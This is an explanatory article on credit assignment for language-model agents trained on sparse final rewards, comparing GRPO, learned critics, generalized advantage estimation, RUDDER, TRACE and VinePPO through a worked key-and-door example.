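# Credit assignment for agents trained on late, sparse rewards: hindsight, retroactive feedback and reward shaping

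## The problem of late rewards and early actions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions led to a later success or failure. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, shifting its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. The problem would be small if every action were rewarded immediately, but in many tasks the reward comes late. A chess program makes forty moves before it wins or loses. A language model working as a software agent opens files, runs searches and edits code dozens of times before a set of tests passes or fails, and that result is often its only reward. Some of its actions matter a great deal, others make no difference, and a few are probably mistakes that it later repairs. Whoever trains the agent has to infer these differences from the test result or use other information.

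Minsky (1961) named the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Winning or losing a game like chess depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked how a learning machine could divide the credit among them. He thought that dividing it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only when the decisions are largely independent of each other, and that machines with such independent decisions are weak problem solvers. His example was a program by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs and, after each success, made every instruction in the successful program more likely to appear again in the same place. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to credit assignment, because a working program owes its success to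 groups of instructions rather than single ones.

Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), studies one branch of the problem, which is how to assign credit over time to the successive actions of one attempt. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) leaves out structural credit assignment, the separate problem of finding which parameters inside a neural network are responsible for an error.

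### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program that makes decisions, and its *environment* is what it acts on, such as a website, a computer desktop, a code repository or a board game. The agent observes all or part of the environment's current state and responds with an *atomic action*, an indivisible move such as a click, a typed string or a tool call. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. For the agents considered here, the policy is a language model that gives a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a in state s. A *trajectory* is one attempt at a task, including all its observations and actions. A *rollout* is an attempt that the trainer samples from the current policy for training.

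*Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup for language-model agents. In each turn, the agent writes out its reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation. In the last turn it gives a final answer, and the whole trajectory then earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. A single reward for success or failure at the end is called an *outcome reward*. It is also the standard example of a *sparse reward*, which is zero at nearly every step.

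The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Often the sum is discounted, so that a reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its face value, with γ a number between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is the same from every step of the trajectory, which is no help in telling the steps apart. What does change along the way is the expectation. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is simply the probability of success. Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the agent has chosen action a, and the *advantage* of the action is the difference:

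A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is, on average, than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Other definitions of credit exist, some of them causal, but the standard training methods use the advantage.

Those methods follow a *policy gradient*. A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, its weights, and for any action the trainer can compute ∇ log π(a | s), the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the action becomes more probable in that state. The update moves the weights along each of these directions in proportion to the advantage of the action:

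update ∝ average over rollouts of Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more frequent and actions with a negative advantage rarer. But the trainer doesn't know the advantages and must estimate one for every action from a record of what the agent did and a single reward at the end.

### A key, a corridor and a door

In a small enough task, one can calculate the correct credit and measure an estimate's error. Suppose an agent starts in a room with a key on the floor. It takes the key or leaves it, with equal probability. It then walks down a left or a right corridor, again with equal probability, and both corridors lead to the same door. The agent tries the door, which opens with probability 0.9 if it has the key and 0.1 if it doesn't. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the door opens, and no other reward.

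The value is 0.9 with the key and 0.1 without it. At the start, the value is the average of the two, 0.5. Taking the key therefore has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and leaving it has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The choice of corridor doesn't change the value, so left and right both have an advantage of 0. Trying the door also has an advantage of 0, because it is the only action available there.

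Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar example, in which the first action alone settles the outcome. Here the outcome also depends on luck at the door, which makes it hard to tell from the reward how much each action contributed. A success is worth 1, which is 0.5 more than the agent could expect at the start. If the agent had the key, that surplus consists of +0.4 for taking the key, 0 for the corridor and +0.1 for luck. If it had no key, the surplus consists of −0.4 for not taking the key and +0.9 for luck. The reward is the same in both cases, and one success in ten happens without the key.

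### GRPO and its uniform credit

*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, is a training method that many builders of language-model agents now start from. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a study of mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The established method at the time, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict values, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves the expense. For each task it samples a group of rollouts and scores every rollout against the others:

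Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The hat marks an estimate. Every step of rollout i gets the same Âᵢ, as does every token (a unit of text that a language model reads and writes) within a step. This is *trajectory-level credit*, whereas *step-level credit* would give each action its own signal.

If three of four rollouts of the key-and-door task succeed, the group's mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success scores 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.577, and the failure scores −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.732.

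| Rollout | Door | GRPO score for every step | True advantage of the key decision | True advantage of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, left | opens | +0.577 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Key, right | opens | +0.577 | +0.4 | 0 |
| No key, left | stays shut | −1.732 | −0.4 | 0 |
| No key, right | opens by luck | +0.577 | −0.4 | 0 |

In the last rollout, GRPO reinforces leaving the key behind as strongly as it reinforces taking the key in each of the first two. Summed over the group, taking the key scores +1.155 and leaving it scores −1.155, which ranks the two actions correctly. But the right corridor also scores +1.155 and the left corridor −1.155, so over these four rollouts GRPO treats the choice of corridor as being as important as the choice to take the key.

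Such errors cancel in the long run. Averaged over all the groups of four that this policy could produce, the GRPO score is about +0.65 for taking the key, −0.65 for leaving it and 0 for either corridor. So uniform credit is noisy here but correct on average, and an agent with enough attempts will learn to pick up the key. In one group out of eight, though, all four rollouts end the same way, so every score is zero and the policy does not change.

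Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that it inflates the scores on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is small there. The lone failure in the group of four already weighs three times as much as each success. In a group of 64 with one failure, the failure would score −7.94 and each success +0.13. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, omits this division. The scores in the group of four would then be +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for the failure, but every step of a rollout would still get the same score.

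GRPO was first used on mathematics questions. In *DeepSeekMath*, each rollout was one written answer of at most 1,024 tokens, and each question had 64 rollouts. Applying one score to every token of an answer that short is crude but tolerable because, as Zhang explains, the answer contains few critical decisions. Even so, *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, because a single reward at the end may be too little for complex problems. Agent training has often kept the single score. The pipeline in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) runs an agent through many tool calls, computes one normalized score for the trajectory, and applies it to every token being trained on. Zhang observes that a wrong tool call at the third turn then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct calls after it.

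### Why the noise grows with the number of steps

If credit is uniform, the contribution of one rollout to the policy gradient has the form

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where b is a baseline such as the average reward. Every step adds a term to the sum, and the same factor R − b multiplies all of them. A step that had no influence on the outcome adds nothing on average. In any particular rollout, however, it adds a push in one direction or the other.

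To compute the size of the effect, suppose the corridor in the key-and-door task has n forks, each a coin flip without consequences, and each decision has one adjustable parameter, its log-odds. At even odds, ∇ log π is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the agent's choice. With a baseline of 0.5, the factor R − b is also +0.5 or −0.5, so every decision contributes +0.25 or −0.25 per rollout. For the key, nine contributions out of ten favour taking it, so their average is 0.2 and their variance is 0.0225. For a fork, the two signs are equally likely, so the average is 0 and the variance is 0.0625. The signal stays at 0.2 however long the corridor is, while the total variance is 0.0225 + 0.0625n, which is 0.085 with one fork and about 3.15 with fifty. Averaging the noise down until its standard deviation equals the signal takes about two rollouts with one fork and 79 with fifty.

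In the toy version, each decision has its own number, so noise at the thirtieth fork doesn't affect the decision about the key. But in a language model, the same weights produce every action, so the random updates from fifty irrelevant decisions also change weights that the one important decision depends on.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the general argument that the variance of the policy-gradient estimate grows nearly linearly with the number of steps. The derivation assumes that the return correlates only weakly with any single action and that the terms for different steps are uncorrelated. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language-model agents that work in turns in *Agentic ESOpt*. Zhang concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one. That figure is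 right if noise means variance, which determines the number of rollouts needed. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of an error, grows only tenfold.

Both derivations are arguments for training with evolution strategies, which add a random perturbation to all the weights, run the whole task, and keep the perturbation in proportion to the reward. The estimate therefore contains no sum over steps. Zheng and colleagues tested the prediction on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells. The agent could fill at most one cell per turn and received only a final reward. With equal computation, evolution strategies and GRPO were competitive at 5 and 10 blanks. At 15, evolution strategies solved 12.5 percentage points more puzzles than the best GRPO run. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the evaluation had only 32 puzzles at each level, so the gap is about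 four puzzles.

An older way to reduce the noise is to discount future rewards. If γ is well below 1, each action is credited only with the rewards that follow soon after it, so the effective number of steps shrinks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* attributes much of the success on Atari video games to discounting, because the effects of an action there often fade quickly, but warns that it biases the estimate when the effects last. In the key example, with fifty forks between the key and the door and γ = 0.9, the decision about the key is credited with 0.9⁵¹ of the reward, or less than half a percent, while the last forks, which do not matter, are credited with nearly all of it. Methods that estimate the value of intermediate states, with a learned predictor or with fresh attempts from the same point, are meant to reduce the noise without this bias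 towards recent actions.

### How long agent trajectories are

Real agents are closer to the long corridor than to the short one, though how much closer depends on the task, the model and what counts as a step. *AgentCompass* (2026) ran seven recent models on eight benchmarks and counted each cycle of model output, tool use and observation as one step. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a 30-billion-parameter model with a 550-billion-parameter one on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in software repositories, and *TokenCast* (2026) measured token consumption on a checked subset of it. *Interlock* (2026) reports on more than 32,000 recorded rollouts of long tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) and *WeaveBench* (2026) give figures for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the tasks in *WeaveBench* also use the command line.

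| Kind of task | Steps per trajectory | Tokens per trajectory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research questions | 10 to 27 (model averages) | – | *AgentCompass* |
| Software repair, SWE-bench Pro | 30 to 76 (model averages) | – | *AgentCompass* |
| Software repair, SWE-bench | 39 to 42 turns for the smaller model, 70 to 74 for the larger (medians) | – | *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* |
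| Software repair, SWE-bench Verified | 15 to 33 calls (medians) | 211,500 to 619,700 (medians) | *TokenCast* |
| Long agent tasks | 27.6 turns with 42.1 tool calls (means) | 84,293 (mean) | *Interlock* |
| Computer use | 55.1 (mean), from 5 to 149 | – | *OSWorld-Pro* |
| Computer use with command line | 76 calls (median of the best attempts), from 14 to 471 | – | *WeaveBench* |

The units differ enough to matter. *Interlock* counts several tool calls in one message as a single turn, so its trajectories have 1.5 times as many calls as turns. *TokenCast* reports high token counts for so few calls, probably because it measures tokens consumed, which counts the same text again each time an agent re-reads its history. The number of steps can depend as much on the model as on the task. On a multilingual set of software repairs in *AgentCompass*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 19 steps and Gemini 3.1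 Pro almost 100.

Zhang puts agent trajectories in general at 10 to 100 or more turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests coding agents in sessions where a user keeps adding requests and corrections, reports one trajectory of over 1,000 steps. The average rollout in *Interlock* is about 80 times as long as the longest answer that GRPO scored in *DeepSeekMath*.

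Long trajectories are also mixed in quality. The tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* divide into 9.2 subgoals on average. Across the trajectories, human annotators judged that the agents had completed 65.3% of the subgoals, made partial progress on 8.4% and never attempted 23.1%. Completed subgoals took 6.2 steps on average, while those that the agents attempted but could not feasibly achieve took 18.8. A reward for success or failure carries at most one bit of information about all this, and GRPO would apply it equally to fifty-five steps, whether or not they were productive.

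## What it means for an action to deserve credit

Judging GRPO's scores by the advantage assumes that the advantage is the right measure of credit, but not everyone chooses that measure. Pignatelli and colleagues found that researchers agree on an informal idea of credit, as the influence of an action on an outcome, but quantify that influence in many different ways. Most measures in use fall into four groups: the advantage, a contrast with a stated alternative, a share of the reward, and a score for how promising or how correct a step looks. All four can assign credit to an obviously good action like taking the key. They give different results, sometimes even with opposite signs, when a run involves luck, redundancy or repair.

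### Four measures of credit

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) argues that the advantage is a causal effect. In statistics, a treatment's effect is the difference between the outcome with that treatment and the outcome with another. An agent may have many alternative actions, so the paper compares each action with what would normally have happened, which is the average outcome under the policy. The argument covers only fully observed environments, where no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

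The advantage also depends on how the policy acts later. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which the first action selects one of two branches. On one branch the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the other a coin flip does. Both branches are worth 0.5 to an agent that acts at random, so choosing the branch where the last action matters has an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues consider this a flaw. For training, though, zero seems right at this stage, because that branch becomes the better choice only once the agent has begun to learn the last action, and its advantage then rises.

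A *causal contrast* compares the action with a particular alternative. Zhang defines it as

Δ = E[R(attempt with a) − R(attempt with a′)]

where both attempts start from the same state and a′ comes from a stated reference distribution. The definition is incomplete until one also states how the attempts continue: under which policy, for how long, and with what check for success. In the key-and-door task, taking the key has a contrast of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 against leaving it. Against the policy's own even mixture of taking and leaving, the contrast is +0.4, which is the advantage again. So the advantage is one contrast among many.

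A *Shapley value* is a share of the reward. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the T actions of a trajectory, and v(Z) is the expected reward if the agent keeps only the actions in the set Z and some default policy replaces the rest. The share of action t is

φₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [v(Z ∪ {t}) − v(Z)]

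with the sum running over all sets Z that don't contain t. In other words, start from an attempt made up of defaults, put the real actions back one at a time in random order, and record how much the expected reward changes when action t goes in. The average over all orders is φₜ. The shares add up to the difference between the real attempt and the default one, equal contributors get equal shares, and an action that never makes a difference gets nothing.

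Computing Shapley values exactly requires considering all 2ᵀ sets of actions, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty actions, so practical versions approximate. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the final reward for a language model's answer among parts of the text. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a team of agents, but simplifies it to the reward with an agent minus the reward with that agent masked out. This causal contrast can differ considerably from a Shapley value.

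The last measure is a score that a model gives to a step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of such a score. A value model predicts the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A *process reward model*, which is trained to score intermediate steps, is supposed to indicate whether the current step is correct. A common way of producing training labels confuses the two, because it labels a step by sampling several continuations from it and checking their final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines a soft label as the fraction of continuations that succeed, and a hard label as 1 if at least one succeeds.

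A score can be useful for picking the best answer and still be poor at finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained one scorer on 860,000 samples with continuation-based labels and another on 264,000 samples with human labels. The scorer trained on human labels was much better at locating the first error in a solution, with an average F1 of 56.5 against 40.1 (F1 here combines accuracy on faulty and faultless solutions). It was slightly worse at choosing the best of eight answers, with 64.9% against 65.9%.

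A prediction of success does not by itself measure what an action contributed. Once the agent has the key, its chance of success is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 after the agent walks down the corridor. If a trainer used the prediction as the reward at each step, the agent would get as much reward for walking down the corridor as for picking up the key.

### A lucky mistake

Suppose the agent leaves the key and the door opens anyway. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, compare such cases to a lottery in which two people pick numbers and one wins. Their choices were equally good, and the difference between them is luck. They proved that the return of any trajectory splits into three parts, which without discounting are

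G = V(s₀) + Σ A + Σ B

The first part is the value at the start, the advantages A are the agent's skill, and B is the luck at each transition. Luck here means the value of what happened minus its expected value. For the lucky run, this gives the earlier figures: 1 = 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.9.

The credit for leaving the key changes if we consider this run alone. Taking the key could not have improved on a reward of 1. With the key and a fresh try at the door, the expected reward would have been 0.9, so leaving the key has a contrast of +0.1. The Shapley method of Li and colleagues redraws chance outcomes in this way wherever the altered run departs from the recorded one. During training it takes its default actions from the agent's own policy, which would leave the key half the time, so the mistake gets a share of +0.05. In a run where the door stays shut, it gets −0.45. Nine in ten keyless runs end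 that way, so the average over all of them is −0.4. This equals the advantage, even though the two measures differ for this run, and a policy gradient depends on the average.

### A step that every agent takes

Trying the door has an advantage of zero, though no attempt can succeed without it. Pan and colleagues point out that the advantages in any state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero, so an action that the policy always takes must have an advantage of zero. This does no harm in training, because the action's probability is already 1. But the zero does not mean that the step was unnecessary. If the agent could also walk away and get nothing, trying the door with the key in hand would have a contrast of +0.9 against walking away, no matter how rarely the agent walked away.

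Shapley values also depend on the choice of default. Li and colleagues computed them for a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 steps. With a random agent as the default, the credit was nearly even across the steps, since success required all of them. They then recomputed the values for the same trajectory, using a default agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door now got almost nothing, because the default agent would have taken them too. The credit went in equal shares to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the default agent would not have made.

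### Two keys, either of which would do

Now suppose the room contains a brass key and a steel key. Either one is certain to open the door, which never opens without a key. The agent takes both. If it had left one behind, the door would still have opened, so each key has a contrast of zero. But if it had taken neither, it would have failed. The same problem arises when an agent finds the same fact through two separate searches.

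Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss this problem using an election won 11 to 0, where no single vote made a difference. They solve it by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given vote. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). Five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. For the keys, N is 1, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

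The Shapley value, with an agent that takes no keys as the default, is also 1/2 for each key, because whichever key is added first raises the reward from 0 to 1, and each is first in half the orders. Shapley values always add up to the total gain in reward over the default, but responsibilities need not. The eleven voters' Shapley values would be 1/11 each, while their responsibilities add up to 11/6. The advantage of taking a key depends on which decision comes first. If the agent decides about the brass key first and takes each key with probability 0.5, its chance of success at the start is 0.75. Taking the brass key raises this to 1, an advantage of +0.25, and taking the steel key then has an advantage of 0.

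Removing one contributor at a time is also a bad substitute for a Shapley value when contributors are redundant. If two agents independently found the answer, the shortcut in *Who Deserves the Reward?* would give each of them zero credit.

Sometimes two actions would each have been enough to produce an outcome, but only one of them actually did. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, provided that the causal model includes which rock hit. A Shapley value calculated only from whether the bottle breaks would divide the credit equally between them.

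### An early error, later repaired

In the single-key example, if an agent that reaches the door without the key goes back for it half the time, the value at the door is 0.5 without the key and 0.9 with it, and the value at the start is 0.7. In a run where the agent leaves the key, returns for it and opens the door, leaving the key has an advantage of −0.2 and going back for it has an advantage of +0.4. GRPO would give both actions the same score. The penalty for leaving the key shrinks as the agent goes back more reliably. If it always went back, the penalty would be zero, unless extra steps reduced the reward.

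The causal contrast of leaving the key rather than taking it depends on whether we hold the later trip back fixed. The contrast is −0.4 if the policy continues freely from each choice, and 0 if the trip back stays fixed, because the agent then has the key at the door either way.

Correctness scores also require a rule for steps that follow an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the solution up to each step, and counts it as erroneous from the first logical error onward. This is sensible for finding the first error, but it leaves no way to reward a correction. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) instead count a step as wrong if it builds on an error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. They also tested three existing scorers on mathematics solutions that all ended in the right answer. The scorers recognized 98%, 79% and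 93% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88%, 27% and 59% of the solutions in which the model had made a mistake and corrected it.

Labels based on continuations tend to err the other way, since a later repair can make a bad step look good. Even without a repair, a bad step can get a good label by chance if the label is a hard one, which counts a step as correct when at least one continuation succeeds. In the original task, an agent without the key succeeds one time in ten, so with eight continuations, leaving the key would be labelled correct 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

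### What a restored state makes possible

So far the probabilities were given. A trainer has only runs to work from, and Zhang states two results about what runs can establish.

A trainer can estimate the causal contrast without bias if it can save and restore the environment. It saves the state just before an action, runs the action and lets the attempt finish. It then restores the state, draws an alternative action from the reference distribution and lets that attempt finish under the same policy, time limit and check for success. The estimate is the average difference in reward over many such pairs. It is unbiased because each branch is a fair sample of one of the two terms in the definition. Both actions must be possible in that state and mean the same thing in both branches. Several training algorithms branch from saved states in this way.

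The branches can use the same random outcomes or independent ones. Using the same outcomes leaves the average difference in reward unchanged but can greatly reduce its variance. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reward is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent picks the better of two actions. If each branch flips its own coin, the difference in reward has a variance of about 5,000 around a true effect of 1. If both branches use the same flip, the difference is always 1.

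Restoring the state means restoring everything that affects the outcome, including files, servers and any hidden state of running programs. Feeding the earlier text back into the model does not reset the outside environment, and Zhang notes that it may not reproduce the model's internal state exactly. Zhang advises running nominally identical branches several times and measuring how much they differ, because this variation limits the precision of any credit estimate.

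### What a transcript can leave undetermined

The negative result is an example of a log from which nobody could work out even the sign of the credit. A hidden fair coin comes up 1 or 0. The text before the action is always the same, the action always equals the coin, and the reward is always 1. Each action therefore appears half the time, always with the same reward. The log omits the reward that the other action would have earned, for which there are two extreme possibilities.

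| Hidden coin | Action taken | Reward in the log | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 would succeed whatever the coin shows, while action 0 would succeed only when the coin is 0. Their average rewards are 1 and 1/2, so the effect of choosing action 1 over action 0 is +1/2. In world B the average rewards are reversed, so the effect is −1/2. Both worlds produce identical logs, so more runs would not help to tell them apart. A language model that reads the transcripts might guess correctly which world produced them, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the transcripts.

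### Agents that cannot go back

Many agents send emails, buy things or use live websites, in settings where nobody can restore an earlier state. Zhang gives two conditions under which logged runs from such agents can still identify a causal contrast between two actions. *Exchangeability* requires that, among runs in the same recorded state, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. *Positivity* requires that both actions have some chance of occurring in that state.

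The coin example fails the first condition. If the log recorded the coin, positivity would fail instead, because the agent never chooses action 0 when the coin is 1. If the log recorded the coin and the agent deviated from it one time in ten, all four combinations of coin and action would appear, and we could tell from the log which world it came from.

In ordinary training, unlike in the example, the policy samples its action at random from probabilities that depend only on the recorded input. The action cannot also depend on a hidden coin, so exchangeability holds by design. This is also why the policy gradient is right on average without resets. Exchangeability can fail in logs where the choice depended on something missing from the record, such as an unsaved screenshot or a human demonstrator's private knowledge. Keeping only the successful runs is also risky, because every record then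 has a reward of 1.

The harder condition to meet in long trajectories is overlap between runs. After twenty turns, hardly any two attempts have the same history, so the trainer has nothing to compare an action with unless it treats similar histories as equivalent or fits a model that generalizes across them. Either step adds an assumption. Zhang therefore ranks evidence for credit in four tiers: comparisons from restored states, logged comparisons that meet both conditions, counterfactuals simulated by a model, and predictive scores. Any of them may improve training, but only the first two support a claim about what an action caused. If some tasks allow resets, a trainer can check the scores that take less computation against actual runs branched from restored states on those tasks before relying on the scores in other tasks.

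## Measuring how each step changed the chance of success

An action's advantage is the average change in value that it causes, plus any immediate reward. A trainer who knew the value at every point of a rollout could calculate each step's credit by subtraction. But it is hard to estimate the value partway through a task, before any reward has arrived. Some methods train a network to predict it, while others estimate it from new attempts started at the same point or from other rollouts that passed through that point.

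### Learned critics

A *critic* is a network that predicts the value of a state. It usually learns from past rollouts, by predicting the return that followed each state. The change between two neighbouring predictions, plus any reward in between, is the *temporal-difference error*:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic is accurate, this error equals the advantage on average. In the key-and-door task, an accurate critic would give the decision about the key a credit of exactly +0.4 or −0.4 and every fork in the corridor 0, so even fifty forks would add no noise. Luck would affect only the credit for trying the door.

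An inaccurate critic can give the important action no credit. Suppose it predicts a 0.5 chance of success at every point until the agent tries the door, whether or not the agent has the key. The temporal-difference error for taking the key is then 0, and all the credit goes to trying the door. More rollouts would not help as long as the critic stayed wrong.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduce this dependence on the critic by adding in the errors of later steps, with declining weights:

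Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the first error, so it is only as good as the critic. At λ = 1, without discounting, all the predictions after the first cancel out, leaving the return minus V(sₜ). This estimate is right on average however bad the critic is, but it depends on all the luck in the rest of the run. With the critic that ignores the key, the estimate for taking the key would be +0.5 in nine runs out of ten and −0.5 in the tenth, for a correct average of +0.4. At λ = 0.9 the average would drop to +0.32, because the door comes two steps later. With fifty forks between the key and the door, it would be less than +0.002.

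Discounting has a similar effect, but Schulman and colleagues point out that it biases the estimate even when the critic is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments, which trained simulated robots to run and to stand up, the best λ was much lower than the best discount factor, γ. They also showed that the formula amounts to a kind of reward shaping that uses the critic's prediction as the potential.

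### Redistributing the final reward

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) assigns credit by training a recurrent network on completed episodes to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions. The network makes a new prediction after every step, and the step's credit is the change from the previous prediction. In a successful run with the key, the predictions would be 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after the agent takes the key, 0.9 after the corridor and 1 once the door is open. Taking the key would therefore get a credit of +0.4, crossing the corridor 0 and opening the door +0.1.

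An accurate critic would give the same three numbers, but RUDDER uses them as new rewards in place of the original one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged if the new rewards in every episode add up to the original return. The three credits add up to 0.5, so to meet this condition the agent must also receive the initial 0.5, which makes no difference to training because no action affects it.

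In the ideal redistribution, the expected future reward is always zero. Once the agent has the key, for instance, the reward in the corridor is 0, and the reward at the door is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, which averages 0. The learner then has to consider only the immediate reward for each action. They also prove that with the original reward, the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay.

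A network that sees the whole episode could predict the return perfectly from the last observation, where the open door is visible, and never learn that the key matters. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. Requiring a good prediction at every step counteracts it, because the early predictions cannot use the open door. In their experiments, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved the scores of proximal policy optimization (PPO) on Atari games, mostly where rewards came late.

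Later methods don't use the step-by-step predictions. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two of them. One fits a reward for every state and action so that the rewards add up to the return, and the other divides the return equally among the steps. Minsky criticized equal division, which would give a step along the corridor as much credit as picking up the key.

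### Rewarding a search for making the answer predictable

A language model that already knows a good deal about the world may be able to judge progress without special training. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use one in this way to train search agents on questions with short, known answers. They freeze a copy of the agent's model before training starts. For each point in a rollout, they compute the average log-probability that the frozen copy assigns to the tokens of the correct answer, given the transcript so far. Reversing the sign and adding a small constant gives a gap d, which shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable. The basic credit for the tool call between points k and k + 1 is

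δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Halving the gap gives a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. A drop from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore gets much more credit than a drop from 5.1 to 5.0, which gets about 0.02. The credits over a whole rollout add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't increase its total credit by adding useless searches.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes more predictable when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore also give each call a share of the progress made by the next two calls, though the credits then no longer add up exactly to the total progress. They mix this signal with the usual GRPO score so that getting the answer right remains the main goal.

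On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 30.0% with GRPO alone. Adding the raw change in log-probability raised the score to 32.4%, and adding the logarithm of the ratio raised it to 35.5%. Looking too far ahead reduced the score to 28.9%. These are single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

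The probability a frozen model assigns to the answer can differ from the agent's chance of finding it, so a search that rules out a false lead may be very useful yet receive little credit. The method also needs one short correct answer to score, which a software repair or a purchase doesn't have.

### Fresh continuations

A more direct way to estimate the value at a given point is to let the agent finish the task from there several times and average the results. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics problems. It cuts each solution into reasoning steps and samples nine continuations from the end of each step. The credit for a step is the success rate after it minus the rate before it, and every token in the step gets that credit. The model does not train on the continuations.

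This also let them check how good a learned critic is. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, they estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one little more often than chance for most of the training, even though it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is adequate by the usual measure. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic partly memorizes the openings of solutions, which resemble each other, and is less accurate on the more varied later steps.

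They also counted how often each method's estimate came within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's estimates eventually did so 65% of the time, and those from fresh continuations did so 70% to 90% of the time. However, an average of nine results is always a multiple of 1/9, so it can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Most of the correct estimates must have been at points where the agent was already almost certain to succeed or fail. This fits their separate finding that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success.

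Estimates from nine continuations per point are still noisy. In the key-and-door task, the estimated credit would be +0.4 for taking the key, with a standard error of about 0.19, and 0 for a corridor, with a standard error of about 0.14. In the version with fifty forks, the variance of the update would be about a twelfth of the variance under uniform credit. But running nine continuations from every point would take as many steps as about 240 complete rollouts, and averaging over 240 ordinary rollouts would reduce the variance much more, if the trainer had enough compute to calculate updates from all of them. Fresh continuations look better suited to a solution with a few reasoning steps than to an agent with dozens of actions, even if the agent's environment can be restored.

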